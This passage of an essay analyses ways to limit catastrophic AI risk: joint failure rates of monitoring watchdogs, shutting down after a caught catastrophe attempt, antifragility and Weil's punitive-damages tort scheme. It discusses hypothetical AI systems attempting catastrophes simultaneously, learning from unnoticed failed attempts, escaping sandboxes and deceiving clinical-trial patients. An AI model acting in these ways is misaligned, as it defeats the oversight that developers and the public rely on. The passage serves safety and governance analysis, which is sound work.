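To support such a safety case, developers need data on joint failures, which takes more work than testing each watchdog separately. By the rule of three, showing that the watchdogs together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions would require about 30,000 dangerous test actions without a joint miss. Even if no dangerous action ever gets through, the watchdogs can also block harmless ones. If each of three watchdogs wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, a billion single-action tasks a year would bring roughly 3 million needless interruptions.

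### Stopping after the first failed attempt

A developer can reduce the risk further by reacting to failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one seriously trying to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts happen one at a time and independently, and each succeeds with probability $s$ or is caught with probability $d$, the chance of a catastrophe is at most

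$$\frac{s}{s+d}$$

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 95 percent chance of being caught, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the developer ignored the attempts it caught, 1,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one catastrophe. If it stopped everything after the first one it caught, the chance would be about 0.1 percent.

This result explains why early warning is so valuable, but a warning helps only if the developer acts on it. After the breach of early July 2026, OpenAI resumed testing within two days. A false alarm under this policy would also cut off every customer's access until the developer had made a new safety case.

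Several attempts may also happen at once. If 1,000 AI systems all acted in the same minute, the developer would have no time to respond, and the chance of at least one success would be back at 63 percent. If an agent's first attempt failed and nobody noticed, the agent could also learn from it and be more likely to succeed on the next one.

### Learning from small shocks

Fault tolerance limits the damage from a failure. In *Position*, a paper on the future of AI safety, Jin and Lee (2025) want AI systems to become safer after each failure, which they describe with Taleb's term "antifragile". A robust system keeps working through a shock, a resilient one recovers from it, and an antifragile one improves because of it.

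Their definition compares the best policy for the real world, $\pi^*$, with the policy that looks best at time $t$ given what people currently believe, $\pi_t^\dagger$:

$$\Delta(t) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t^\dagger)$$

$V$ is how well each policy would do in reality, so $\Delta(t)$ is how much performance is lost because of the mistaken beliefs. Jin and Lee average a version of this gap over time. They call a system antifragile if the average falls and fragile if it rises.

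For example, wrongly letting an AI system run the power grid cost the operator \$3,000 a day compared with manual control. If the operator learned the true risk from a near miss after 100 days, this extra daily cost would fall to zero. Its average since the start would be \$3,000 for the first 100 days, \$1,500 after 200 days and \$300 after 1,000 days.

But a falling average doesn't prove that a system is still improving. In the example, all the learning happened on one day, but the average kept falling for years. Measuring the gap is an even bigger problem, because it requires knowing how each policy would do in the real world, including in disasters that nobody has imagined. In practice, developers can measure it only on the scenarios they test. A system could look more antifragile every year while a danger missing from those tests grew.

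Jin and Lee also claim that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They rely on theorems by Lee and colleagues, which show that distorted perceptions can lead to bad choices. The theorems don't show that real developers have such perceptions, so "possible" would be a better word than "inevitable".

Their advice doesn't depend on this claim. They recommend testing AI systems repeatedly after release, inviting outsiders to attack them, simulating events that seem impossible, and keeping a shared public list of known weaknesses. They treat "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a warning sign, because a single test can't cover threats that keep changing.

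These measures use computing power and expert time even if no catastrophe would have happened, although they should also prevent ordinary failures. Testing a live system could disrupt it, and publishing a weakness could help an attacker, so Jin and Lee would run risky tests in simulations and delay some disclosures until developers have had time to fix the problem.

Learning from small shocks could also fail to prepare a system for a large one. In the weather experiments, models trained on weaker tropical storms could not forecast the strongest ones. A company that repairs a flaw after every minor escape from a sandbox may likewise become good at preventing only minor escapes. Antifragility is most useful when the small failures have the same cause as the catastrophe, and it can't help if the first large shock destroys the system or the people who would have learned from it.

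### Charging companies for disasters that haven't happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use lawsuits over small failures to discourage large ones. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters in which compensation would be impossible, which he calls uninsurable risks. He explains in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it could be even larger.

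Weil's solution is punitive damages, which a court can add to a victim's compensation. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives patients into taking part, and some become ill. The patients can sue, and the case shows that the system was willing to deceive people to achieve its goal. Weil would make the company pay for the patients' injuries and for the catastrophe that the same flaw could have caused.

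Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages would be

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

Here $N$ is the expected harm from uninsurable disasters, $C_P$ is the plaintiff's own loss, and $C_T$ is the total loss for which the company could expect to pay ordinary compensation. $E_P$ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the uninsurable risk by 10 percent. $E_A$ is the average of this measure for all such injuries.

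In an invented example, an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. If a court values each life at \$10 million, $N$ is \$100 million. An injured patient loses \$1 million, which is one-twentieth of the \$20 million in expected losses. If the patient's injury has an average connection with the larger danger, the punitive damages are one-twentieth of $N$, or \$5 million. If the connection is only a fifth as strong as average, they are \$1 million.

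This gives companies a reason to fix the underlying danger. A company would owe less in punitive damages if it made a catastrophe less likely, but about the same total if it reduced only the number of ordinary injuries. Weil's plan also uses the general liability law that Dickinson prefers, though it would greatly change what companies must pay for under that law.

A jury would still have to choose the probability of catastrophe used in the formula. Weil suggests that specialists could test whether a system is able and inclined to follow particular routes to a catastrophe, then add up the expected harm. They would have to use only the information available when the company made its decision, without adjusting for the injury that followed. The jury's figure would only need to fall within the range that a reasonable person could have reached, but for AI that range could be enormous. If one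 expert put the risk in the example at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, $N$ could be \$100 million or \$10 billion.

The payments could also exceed what a company can afford. Weil mentions a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. Valuing 8 billion lives at \$10 million each gives an $N$ of \$80 billion. If only one in ten such systems caused an injury that led to a lawsuit, each lawsuit would have to award \$800 billion for companies to pay the full expected cost on average. Weil writes that $C_T$ should be easy to estimate because it is the harm the system has actually done. But using actual rather than expected harm would reduce the payment to \$80 billion, and a company with a 1 in 10 chance of paying it would face only a tenth of the expected cost.

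Insurance might help address events without a track record. Weil's framework, as described in an announcement of his talk (Harvard College, 2026), includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not negligent. But insurers have no more accident data than anyone else, so they might set premiums far too low or refuse to sell the policy.

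The payments are meant to charge companies for creating a risk, so companies owe them even if the catastrophe never happens. If juries overestimate the risk, however, companies might abandon useful products.

A more serious weakness is that the plan works only if a smaller accident comes first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give this kind of warning. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the large one. For example, they could train a model never to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave its tendency to deceive people elsewhere. Weil would reduce the incentive to do this by giving heavy weight to $E_P$, but measuring $E_P$ requires knowing how the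 catastrophe would happen.

For reasons like these, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate the most capable AI systems directly. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) because liability makes companies bear the cost of the risks they create. His argument is strongest for dangers that also cause smaller accidents. Nobody can sue in time to prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning, so any protection has to be in place before the system is released.
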